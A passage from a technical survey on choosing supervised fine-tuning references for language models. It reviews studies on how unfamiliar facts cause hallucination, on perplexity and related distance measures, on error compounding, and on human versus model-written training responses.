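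A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned regardless of familiarity, and it declined about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The effect of the "I don't know" references therefore depends on which questions they are attached to. References written by experts who never need to say "I don't know" would teach a model to answer obscure questions in an expert's manner. Kang and colleagues say their account explains entirely unfamiliar examples but not partly familiar ones.

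### Half-known facts

If unknown facts do harm, references whose facts the model knows best might be the safest. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with training sets that were each drawn from a single category.

| Training questions | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |
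| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the best result. Compared with training on HighlyKnown questions, it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. This may be because the model has more to learn from answers it gives only some of the time than from answers it knows well, but doesn't have to learn new facts. Training on the natural mixture did as well when stopped early, so a developer who stops in time may not need to select questions.

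Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA models. They trained the models for one epoch on questions about ten location-related topics, then tested them on new questions from those topics and from 14 others. The scores below are for models trained on 1,920 examples.

| Mastery level of the training facts | LLaMA-3-8B, same topics | LLaMA-3-8B, other topics | LLaMA-3-70B, same topics | LLaMA-3-70B, other topics |
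|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never correct) | 45.5 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 52.9 |
| 1 (up to 25%) | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| 2 (25–50%) | 57.5 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| 3 (50–75%) | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| 4 (over 75%) | 53.9 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 53.3 |

Level 2 is best in every column. Each score is the unweighted average of five accuracies, one for test questions at each mastery level, so the few well-known questions count as much as the many obscure ones. Weighting the 8B model's same-topic results by the number of test questions at each level gives about 31, 42, 44, 40 and 39 for levels 0 to 4. Level 2 still scores highest, but level 1 moves up to second. A developer whose users ask mostly about obscure facts should therefore be slower to discard references with poorly mastered facts, as long as the model sometimes gets those facts right.

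More training data often lowered scores. In the 8B models that Ye and colleagues analysed further, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered the same-topic score from 55.3 to 45.0 at level 0 and from 58.0 to 52.4 at level 1. The score fell by 0.5 points at level 2 and 1.4 at level 3, and rose by 1.3 at level 4. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 14 points, appears to compare 1,920 level-0 examples with 240 level-2 examples, so it combines the effects of quantity and mastery. With 240 examples, levels 2 and 3 scored almost the same, so choosing references by mastery matters more in larger sets.

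Ye and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with the starting model's to see what the extra examples did. They took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely first tokens on well-mastered questions, rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten, and computed the KL divergence. The divergence decreased from 60 to 240 examples and then increased, most steeply for levels 0 and 1. Accuracy on the same questions fell as the divergence grew.

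They also tried undoing part of the training by resetting the parameters with the largest relative change to their original values. Resetting 20% raised the score of the model trained on 1,920 level-0 examples from 45.0 to 54.8, and that of the level-2 model from 58.8 to 62.2. But resetting 40% cut the level-1 model's score to 22, and resetting 60% reduced every model's score almost to zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary. That figure is a share of the total relative change, which gives great weight to parameters that started near zero, so it probably overstates how much of the training was wasted.

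The level-0 result does not fully agree with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that unknown facts are harmless until the model learns them. After its single epoch of training, the 8B model answered only 17% of its level-0 training questions correctly, yet the damage was already large. This may be because Gekhman and colleagues mixed Unknown questions with Known ones, whereas every fact in Ye and colleagues' level-0 set was unmastered.

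Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give evidence for that explanation in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of them by further pretraining, so they controlled exactly which facts the model knew. During SFT they replaced some of the known facts of one type, such as majors, with unknown ones. Accuracy declined gradually at first if the remaining known majors stayed in the training set, but even a small number of unknown majors did severe damage if they were the only majors in it. A dataset with a low overall share of unknown facts could therefore still be harmful if those facts are concentrated in one subject.

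### How known facts get lost

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat hallucinations from fine-tuning as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown questions. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and its held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. It then learned the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, final held-out accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

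Scores on MaybeKnown facts fell more, by 18 to 19 points in the two larger models. The most useful facts to train on are therefore also easier for a model to lose when a dataset adds unknown ones.

Kaplan and colleagues propose that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. They treat factual memory as a matrix $W$ that links an internal representation of the subject, $k$, to an output direction for each answer, $u$. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ adds

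$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_j^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The bracket is the SFT gradient on the logits with its sign reversed, expressed in output directions. For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ then changes by

$$\eta\; u_y^\top(u_a - \bar u)\;\cdot\; k_j^\top k_h$$

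The last factor measures how similar the two subjects' representations are. Suppose the model learns that an invented town, Bergadena, is in Greece. That training step also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. The model loses its old answer once another becomes more probable, which happens sooner if the old answer had only a small lead. A small lead would explain why MaybeKnown facts are so easily forgotten.

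To test the theory, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented places. Some had place-like names recombined from real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Held-out accuracy dropped by 39 points with a million place-like names, but never by more than 4 points with identifiers. The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a place-like name with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 facts of each of the four kinds, the drops were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, and they were larger for names that the model, before fine-tuning, represented as more similar to real cities.

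The model fitted a million facts with random identifiers without much loss, which is good evidence that it doesn't run out of storage. Kaplan and colleagues also treat this as evidence against the idea that SFT teaches a general habit of guessing, because the model saw the same number of unknown facts in each condition. That inference is weaker, because a model might learn to guess only about things with place-like names, which would produce the same pattern.

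Zucchet and colleagues located similar damage inside a much smaller model. They trained a network with 44 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies. It first learned how common each attribute was, then stopped improving while it developed the attention patterns that fetch information about a named person, and finally learned facts about individuals. When the researchers fine-tuned it on new people, much of its knowledge of the old ones disappeared within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed. A simple network without attention behaved the same way, so the researchers conclude that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations.

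Dang and colleagues found instead that learning unknown facts weakened their models' attention to the person's name in the question, and that the models hallucinated more as this attention weakened. Both results may be right for their own models, since one team trained a tiny network from scratch and the other fine-tuned a pretrained model. But because the results conflict, attention is not yet a dependable sign of this kind of harm.

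### Fixes tested on short questions

Early stopping is the easiest fix, and removing the Unknown references also works. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". In the half-Unknown set, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8% at the early stop, and it was still 61.8% after 50 epochs. The model made fewer errors, but it answered only 59% of the questions at the early stop, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the true answers.

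Sometimes the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts and keep a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then continue with the full set, adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the teacher's token probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

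They compared this with freezing parts of the network and with several methods that limit changes to the weights. Of these methods, LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights, and EWC penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for known facts.

| Method (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Held-out known facts, % correct | New facts learned, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
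| Updating only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| EWC, best setting | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Standard SFT without unknown facts | 95.8 | – |

Updating only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This method suits a developer who wants the model to learn only the format and style of the references. According to an appendix, updating the whole attention block was not restrictive enough for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so developers would need to test which parts to freeze in each model.

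Mixing old material back in gives less consistent protection. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replaying the old biographies during fine-tuning helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Dang and colleagues added a small amount of known data near the end of training, which substantially reduced hallucination and restored attention to names. Both approaches require the developer to know which facts the model has already learned.

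### From short answers to long responses

Most references are longer than a short answer like "Punta Gorda", and a single one can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured this in 3,468 English prompts and responses from OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers. GPT-5 mini, a strong model, split each response into separate claims and, for each claim that required knowledge, wrote five questions. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.

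By that test, the model knew 79% of the claims in these human-written references that required knowledge. GPT-5 mini then removed the unknown claims and replaced a reference with a refusal where too little remained. Becker and colleagues call this Recall Rewrite. They compared it with standard SFT and with UNIT-cut, an earlier method that drops claims to which the starting model gives a low probability. Each trained model wrote texts on 500 varied real-world subjects (WildHalu) and 500 people (Biographies), and an automatic fact-checker counted the supported claims.

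| Training references | WildHalu: claims supported, % | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported, % | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6 | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0 | 5,061 | 4 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2 | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1 | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2 | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite made the responses more reliable but less informative. Judging from the figures, on biographies it removed roughly 7,000 unsupported claims and lost 2,500 supported ones, which many developers would accept. On WildHalu, it removed about 1,300 unsupported claims but lost 1,900 supported ones. UNIT-cut improved reliability less but lost almost no supported claims, so it may be the better choice when users want full answers. In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues reproduced the effect by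 varying only the share of known claims in the training data, which supports the causal claim.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested ordinary instruction data, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose responses come from a model. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training, peaked at 86.9% across the runs and ended at 79.5% under standard SFT. Most of the 7.4-point fall from the peak was therefore the loss of an early gain, and the net loss was 2.5 points. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2%, and a model judge rated the responses slightly better than those from standard SFT. The 15-point drop in the controlled experiment, where half the references stated unknown facts, is therefore a poor guide to the damage from a typical instruction set.

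Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make long responses more factual. They rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, using a reward model designed to give low scores when it lacked the relevant knowledge. The share of true facts rose from 47% with standard SFT to 64% in biographies, and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. This shows that a model can learn to leave out doubtful details, but the experiment didn't change the SFT references, so it provides little evidence about which references to keep.

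### From facts to reasoning

A reference may include reasoning steps and still depend on a fact the model doesn't know. Dang and colleagues built such tasks from their invented people. One asks whether two people's majors belong to the same field, and the reference states each major, assigns it to a field and compares the fields. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 12 such tasks together with plain factual questions, and replaced the facts in one task with ones the model didn't know.

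Accuracy fell most on the altered task, but also fell on every other group of tasks. It fell more on plain factual questions, including those about real people and places unrelated to the invented ones, than on the other reasoning tasks. Further tests suggested that the harm spreads more between prompts that share words than between prompts that share meaning. A developer who adds reasoning references with unfamiliar facts should therefore test plain factual recall as well as reasoning.

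These tasks all consist of recalling a fact and applying a fixed procedure to it. A mathematics solution can be beyond a model even if it contains no obscure facts, because the difficulty lies in choosing the steps. Mastery can still be measured by how often the model solves the problem, but the experiments with half-known facts don't show that a model learns most from problems it solves only some of the time. They also don't show whether an unfamiliar theorem or programming method does as much damage as an unfamiliar birthplace. It may do less, since the model can practise a method on many problems but has to learn each birthplace separately.

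## Measuring how far a reference lies from the model's own output

A reference can state only facts the model has already learned and still be text the model would almost never produce. A reference's distance is how much it differs from the starting model's own outputs, and several papers call a small distance "familiarity". Developers can measure distance in several ways, which differ in the resources they need and the kinds of text they measure inaccurately.

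### Perplexity and the initial training loss

Perplexity under the starting model takes the least compute of any measure. It is the exponential of the reference's average loss per token. A developer runs the model once over each prompt and its reference and records the probability of each reference token, without training the model or generating text.

The initial training loss is the loss that training software reports at the first step, before the weights have changed. For a single reference, it is the logarithm of the perplexity. For a batch, it depends on how the software averages. Suppose a batch holds a 10-token reference with a loss of 3 per token and a 190-token reference with a loss of 0.5 per token. The average over all 200 tokens is 0.63, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.9, although the short reference has a perplexity of 20. A batch can therefore have a low initial loss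 even when it contains short references that are very unlike the model's output. The initial loss also changes if the software counts the prompt's tokens.

Both measures depend on the exact words of the reference. Suppose the prompt asks how many cookies each person gets when 16 people share 96, and the model gives the tokens of three possible references these (invented) probabilities:

| Reference | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
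|---|---|---|
| Each person gets 6 cookies. | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.97, 0.9, 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Everyone pockets 6 apiece. | 0.01, 0.0005, 0.95, 0.02, 0.9 | 26 |
| Each person gets 5 cookies. | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.005, 0.9, 0.95 | 3.3 |

The model predicts the correct answer, giving "6" a probability of 0.95 even after the odd opening "Everyone pockets". The words "Everyone", "pockets" and "apiece" account for 99% of the second reference's loss. The third reference is wrong, but its perplexity is only an eighth of the second's. A developer who discarded references with a perplexity above 10 would therefore lose the second reference, which is correct, and keep the third.

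Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, explain the problem with a formula for ideal familiarity. Let $s(y, \hat y)$ measure how similar two responses are in meaning. The familiarity of a candidate $\hat y$ is its average similarity to the responses $y$ that the model might give:

$$F(\hat y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y, \hat y)$$

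If $s$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, $F$ is the probability of $\hat y$, which perplexity is based on. But if a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 wordings of the same correct answer, each wording has a probability of 1%, even though the model gives that answer every time.

Perplexity can also understate how far a reference lies from the model's own output. Ren and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o, write answers that were as repetitive as possible. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, these answers had a perplexity of 4.5 under Mistral-7B, compared with 6.3 for GPT-4o's ordinary direct answers. Mistral-7B was unlikely to write such repetitive text itself, but once the repetition starts, the next words are easy to predict.

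### Self-aligned perplexity

Computing $F$ directly would take many samples and a reliable measure of meaning. Ren and colleagues propose a shortcut, self-aligned perplexity, which shows the model an example of its own style before measuring the reference:

1. Have the starting model answer a small set of prompts from the dataset, usually 50, and preferably drop the wrong answers.
2. For each reference, add to the prompt the model's answer to a different question, with an instruction to follow its style closely.
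3. Compute the perplexity of the reference after this longer prompt, then average over the set.

If $e$ is the added example, the measure for one reference of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, e, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The example comes from a different question so that the model can copy its style but not its answer. To show that the model copies the style of examples, the researchers used GPT-4o's direct answers as the examples on PIQA. The perplexity of the repetitive answers rose from 4.5 to 6.7 and that of the direct answers fell from 6.3 to 6.0, so the direct answers now had the lower perplexity.

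The method requires a model that can follow an instruction to imitate an example. All three models in the experiments were chat models, so the method may work less well on base models. It also cannot detect errors, because a wrong answer in the model's own style will still score well.

### Comparing a reference with the model's own samples

Some prompts allow many more responses than others. A poem usually has a higher perplexity than a piece of arithmetic even if the model wrote both, so a developer who ranked a mixed dataset by perplexity would partly be ranking the prompts. One correction is to sample $m$ responses $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_m$ to the same prompt and subtract their average loss per token from the reference's:

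$$g(x, y) = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\log p_\theta(\tilde y_k \mid x)}{|\tilde y_k|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. A gap near zero means that the reference is about as predictable as the model's own responses. This measure takes much more compute than perplexity because it requires generating samples. The developer has to sample from the model's unmodified probabilities, since settings that favour likely tokens make the samples unusually predictable and so widen the gap.

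Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, avoid the sampling. Their Distribution Discriminant Theory uses a score for each token:

$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(y_t) + H[p_t]$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$ and $H[p_t]$ is its entropy. The entropy equals the average loss of a token that the model samples at that position, so the score compares the writer's token with the model's typical choice. If the model wrote the text, the scores average zero. In the earlier example, where the model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08), the entropy is 1.21. The four scores are +0.39, +0.11, −0.68 and −1.31, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, is zero.

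The developer adds up the scores over the reference, and a very negative total suggests that the model didn't write the text. This takes only one pass over the text, because the model computes the whole distribution at each position anyway. The researchers prove that adding the entropy separates the model's tokens from other writers' tokens better than adding any other quantity computed from $p_t$. Intuitively, adding the entropy removes the differences between positions where the next token is easy to predict and those where it is hard, which would otherwise hide the differences between writers.

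In tests on several models, the total score separated dataset responses from the models' own. Most tokens had similar scores in both, and the difference came from a few tokens with very negative scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute these low scores to style, such as the choice of conjunctions and transitional words. A reference that seems far from the model's output may therefore differ from it in only a few words.

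The theory's claim about foreign text needs a correction. The paper gives the average score on text from another distribution $q_t$ as $-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$, which can never be positive. Writing out the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\varphi_t] = -\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t) + H[p_t] - H[q_t]$$

The last two terms cancel only if the writer's choices vary as much as the model's. A writer who always continues with "all" scores +0.39 each time, although the KL divergence is 0.82. The gap $g$ adjusts for length but otherwise has the same weakness. Both measures can therefore make formulaic writing look closer to the model's output than it is.

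### Length, formatting and chat templates

Total log-probability favours short responses. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about one in a million. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a lower joint probability, even though each is easier to predict. Averaging per token removes this bias but can favour long responses, because the opening, where the model has the least context, makes up a smaller share of them. Comparing references of similar length is safer.

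Formatting can affect this distance as much as content does. In one mathematics example from *Towards On-Policy SFT*, the model writes in markdown, a simple notation for headings and bold type. The model assigns lower probability to a plain-prose reference wherever it would have started a heading, even if the reasoning is identical.

A chat template is the fixed text and special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Changing it changes the probabilities the model assigns to the reply, as does adding an example to the prompt. On PIQA, a step-by-step example lowered Mistral-7B's perplexity on the same direct answers from GPT-4o from 6.3 to 4.1. Developers should measure distance with the template they will use in training, and either always include the end-of-reply marker or always leave it out. A base model may have seen little text in that template, so part of its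 initial loss may reflect the format and disappear after a few training steps.

Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. A 100-character reference with a total loss of 30 has a perplexity of 4.5 under a tokenizer that splits it into 20 tokens and 3.3 under one that splits it into 25. Loss per character avoids this problem because it is 0.3 in both cases.

### Whether distance predicts the value of training data

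*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, from 1,070 training runs on 12 base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the models had been trained mainly on English and others mainly on Chinese or Japanese. The ten training datasets, all in English, covered general instructions, programming, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. In the main comparison, each run used 1,000 examples from one dataset and the same prompt template. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 12 benchmarks and reported results mainly for ten of the 12 base models.

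Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to bring larger gains, and the correlation was clear for many models and tasks. Average text length was only modestly related to the gains. Similarity between a training dataset and a benchmark, measured by using a small language model to compare their texts, had no statistically significant correlation with the gains (0.112).

Topic still matters to a developer with a specific goal, because mathematics data helped most on mathematics and programming data helped on programming. With only ten datasets, a correlation within one model must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The datasets also differ in more than perplexity. For example, the FLAN collection of question-answering tasks lowered scores on most benchmarks, which could be due to its terse answers as much as to its distance from the models' output.

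Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, tried to predict the results of individual fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different datasets and training settings, and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Their predictor uses 14 features that describe the dataset, including the mean and spread of the references' perplexity, and 10 from a trial run of 100 training steps, including the initial loss and how steadily the loss falls.

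| Base model | Typical error, perplexity alone | Correlation, perplexity alone | Typical error, TuneAhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.58 | 0.92 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.01 | 0.81 | 5.02 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 9.37 | 0.85 | 3.75 |

The errors are root mean squares in percentage points. Despite the correlation of 0.92, the error is too large to tell reliably from perplexity alone which of two datasets is better when their results differ by 3 points. The correlation is high partly because the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, judging from the reported fit. In one failed run, the model scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Perplexity may therefore be more useful for identifying failed runs than for ranking reasonable ones.

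TuneAhead's predictions depended most on how stable the loss was during the trial run and how little it changed when the weights were perturbed. Outliers and near-duplicates in the dataset came next. In the failed run, removing these and using gentler training settings raised the score to 48.7%. A developer who checked only perplexity might have blamed the references' style, when near-duplicates and training settings were at least partly responsible. TuneAhead needs a collection of completed runs on each new base model, so it is impractical for many small projects.

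### Choosing the likeliest response

A stronger test keeps the prompts fixed and changes only the responses. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, a method that collects several responses to each prompt, computes the probability of each under the starting model, and trains on the most likely one.

In the first experiment, the researchers took about 80,800 prompts on programming, mathematics and logic from the UltraInteract dataset, sampled new responses from six models, and filtered the responses by their final answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% on the benchmarks when trained on the responses GRAPE selected. It averaged 38.8% when trained on responses from the strongest of the six models, Llama 3.1 405B, and 31.7% when trained on a random selection three times as large as GRAPE's. Because of the filter, errors in the final answers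 are unlikely to explain these differences.

GRAPE's largest reported advantage over the original UltraInteract responses was 11.6 points, on Qwen2.5-7B. But two of the nine scores averaged for the original responses are identical to scores in the table's row for Llama-3.2-3B, which may be a copying error. Without those two tests, the advantage would be 7.4 points.

The second experiment used existing responses to 350,400 prompts from the training data of two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. These are the average scores:

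| Training responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest response (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random response | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least likely response | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All responses, about three per prompt | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

For all three models, training on the most likely responses gave the best average result, and the least likely responses did worse than randomly chosen ones. But the researchers did not filter the responses further, so the least likely ones may also have contained more errors. The published table labels the least likely responses "Highest", apparently by mistake.

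Perplexity is less useful when the candidate responses are all correct and similar in quality. Ren and colleagues compared up to seven ways of producing responses, such as asking a strong model to answer directly or step by step. In one case, Mistral-7B learned grade-school mathematics better from step-by-step answers (62.7% against 59.2%), even though their perplexity was higher (2.09 against 1.96). Self-aligned perplexity ranked the two correctly, giving the step-by-step answers the lower score (2.26 against 2.45).

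On tasks where extra training data made a noticeable difference, the rank correlation between self-aligned perplexity and training results was only 0.34 to 0.49, depending on the model. It was also unstable when measured with ten prompts instead of 50, ranging from 0.08 to 0.39 for Llama 3. Across all tasks, choosing a method by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average method and about 63.5% for the best single method. A developer who already has several good sources of responses can therefore expect only a small gain from measuring distance.

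The responses closest to the model's own output are not the best training data either. Zhang, Dai and Peng fine-tuned a copy of a base model, sampled solutions from it and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average score of 29.4%, compared with 36.8% for training on the original UltraInteract responses. They attribute the lower score to a loss of diversity, though the fine-tuned copy may also have made more mistakes than the original sources.

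Low distance is also a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a reference. Memorised solutions and trivial answers both have a perplexity close to 1, but training on them changes the model very little. Selecting the lowest-perplexity references from a dataset with mixed prompts could fill the training set with such texts. GRAPE avoids part of this problem because it keeps every prompt and selects only among the responses to that prompt, but it could still select a memorised response over a new one. Developers should therefore check for memorisation before they rank references by distance.

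### Errors that build up during generation

Distance here means how much the references differ from the starting model's output. Teacher forcing causes a different distribution shift, because a model trained to continue reference text has to continue its own text in use, including its mistakes.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, have worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a program makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step when it follows the expert's path. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier result that over $T$ steps of acting alone, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most

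$$T^2\varepsilon$$

if each step costs between 0 and 1. For a 200-token answer and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 40. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be only 0.2.

The true number of mistakes depends on the task. The paper gives an exact formula for one unfavourable case, which matches a sequence built from two symbols where one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake reverses it. With the same numbers, the program makes 17.7 mistakes on average. Doubling the sequence length raises this to 62.5, about three and a half times as many.

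The researchers' remedy, called DAgger, lets the program act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds those answers to the training data. After several rounds, the extra cost is at most roughly

$$uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the program's own path, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the bound for the 200-token answer is 0.2. If a wrong step ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. A slip in wording is usually easy to recover from, while a wrong number early in a calculation can spoil the rest unless the writer goes back to correct it. For language models, DAgger would mean paying people to continue the model's own partial answers, which is much more laborious than collecting ordinary references.

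The quadratic bound is not inevitable for a model trained with the usual SFT loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse training with that loss, which they call log-loss. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward for one response, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the learner can represent. If every token can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to length. Ignoring constants, the older analysis has an extra factor of $T$, which is 200 for the 200-token answer. If the whole response gets a single mark between 0 and 1, then $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on length.

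This result has three conditions. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, which language models do. It must be able to represent a policy that matches the expert exactly. And the expert must be deterministic, always making the same choice in the same situation.

Human writers do not meet the last condition, because two people rarely answer a prompt in the same words. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, the shortfall generally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every token can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the response's length. In the worst case, this happens even when an expert corrects the learner's own attempts. If the whole response gets a single score, the number needed still does not depend on length.

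In the researchers' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the learner's shortfall. Simplified tests on text generation gave broadly the same result, with some exceptions. Developers usually grade a mathematics solution as a whole, so long references may be less risky there than the quadratic bound suggests. But the guarantee holds only if the model can represent the writer's behaviour, which is doubtful when writers rely on facts, tools or private notes the model lacks.

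## Human-written against model-written training responses

The simplest way to test human-written references is to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with people's answers and the other with a model's. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, did this with two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. They used five datasets in which people had written out the reasoning or the code: GSM8K, the algebra problems from MATH, the commonsense questions of ECQA, and the programming sets MBPP and HumanEval. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the model-written references. In mathematics, GPT-4 and Claude saw only the problem. For ECQA, they also saw the correct option and had to explain it.

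The training sets were small, with 1,000 examples each for mathematics and ECQA, 374 for MBPP and 82 for HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Task | Model trained | Before training | Human references | GPT-4 references | Claude references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama-2-13B | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
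| MATH algebra | Mistral-7B | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| MATH algebra | Llama-2-13B | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | Mistral-7B | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA | Llama-2-13B | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| MBPP | Mistral-7B | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| MBPP | Llama-2-13B | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| HumanEval | Mistral-7B | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | Llama-2-13B | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

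Mistral-7B scored 41.3% on GSM8K before any training. Training on human solutions raised its score to only 43.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions raised it to 59.7%. The gap was smaller on ECQA, where human explanations raised Mistral's score by almost 18 points and GPT-4's raised it by only about 4 points more than that.

Llama-2-13B gained less from the switch to model-written responses. Its three MBPP scores differ by one or two problems out of 500, and on HumanEval it solved one more problem out of 164 after training on human code than after training on Claude's. Training on human solutions also sometimes transferred better to other tasks. After training on algebra, Llama scored 36.0% on GSM8K with human solutions, 35.0% with GPT-4's and 31.7% with Claude's.

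Greater accuracy probably does not explain GPT-4's advantage. The researchers do not appear to have removed GPT-4's mathematical mistakes, since they warned in their instructions for paraphrasing its answers that some might be wrong.

### Detail, wording and perplexity

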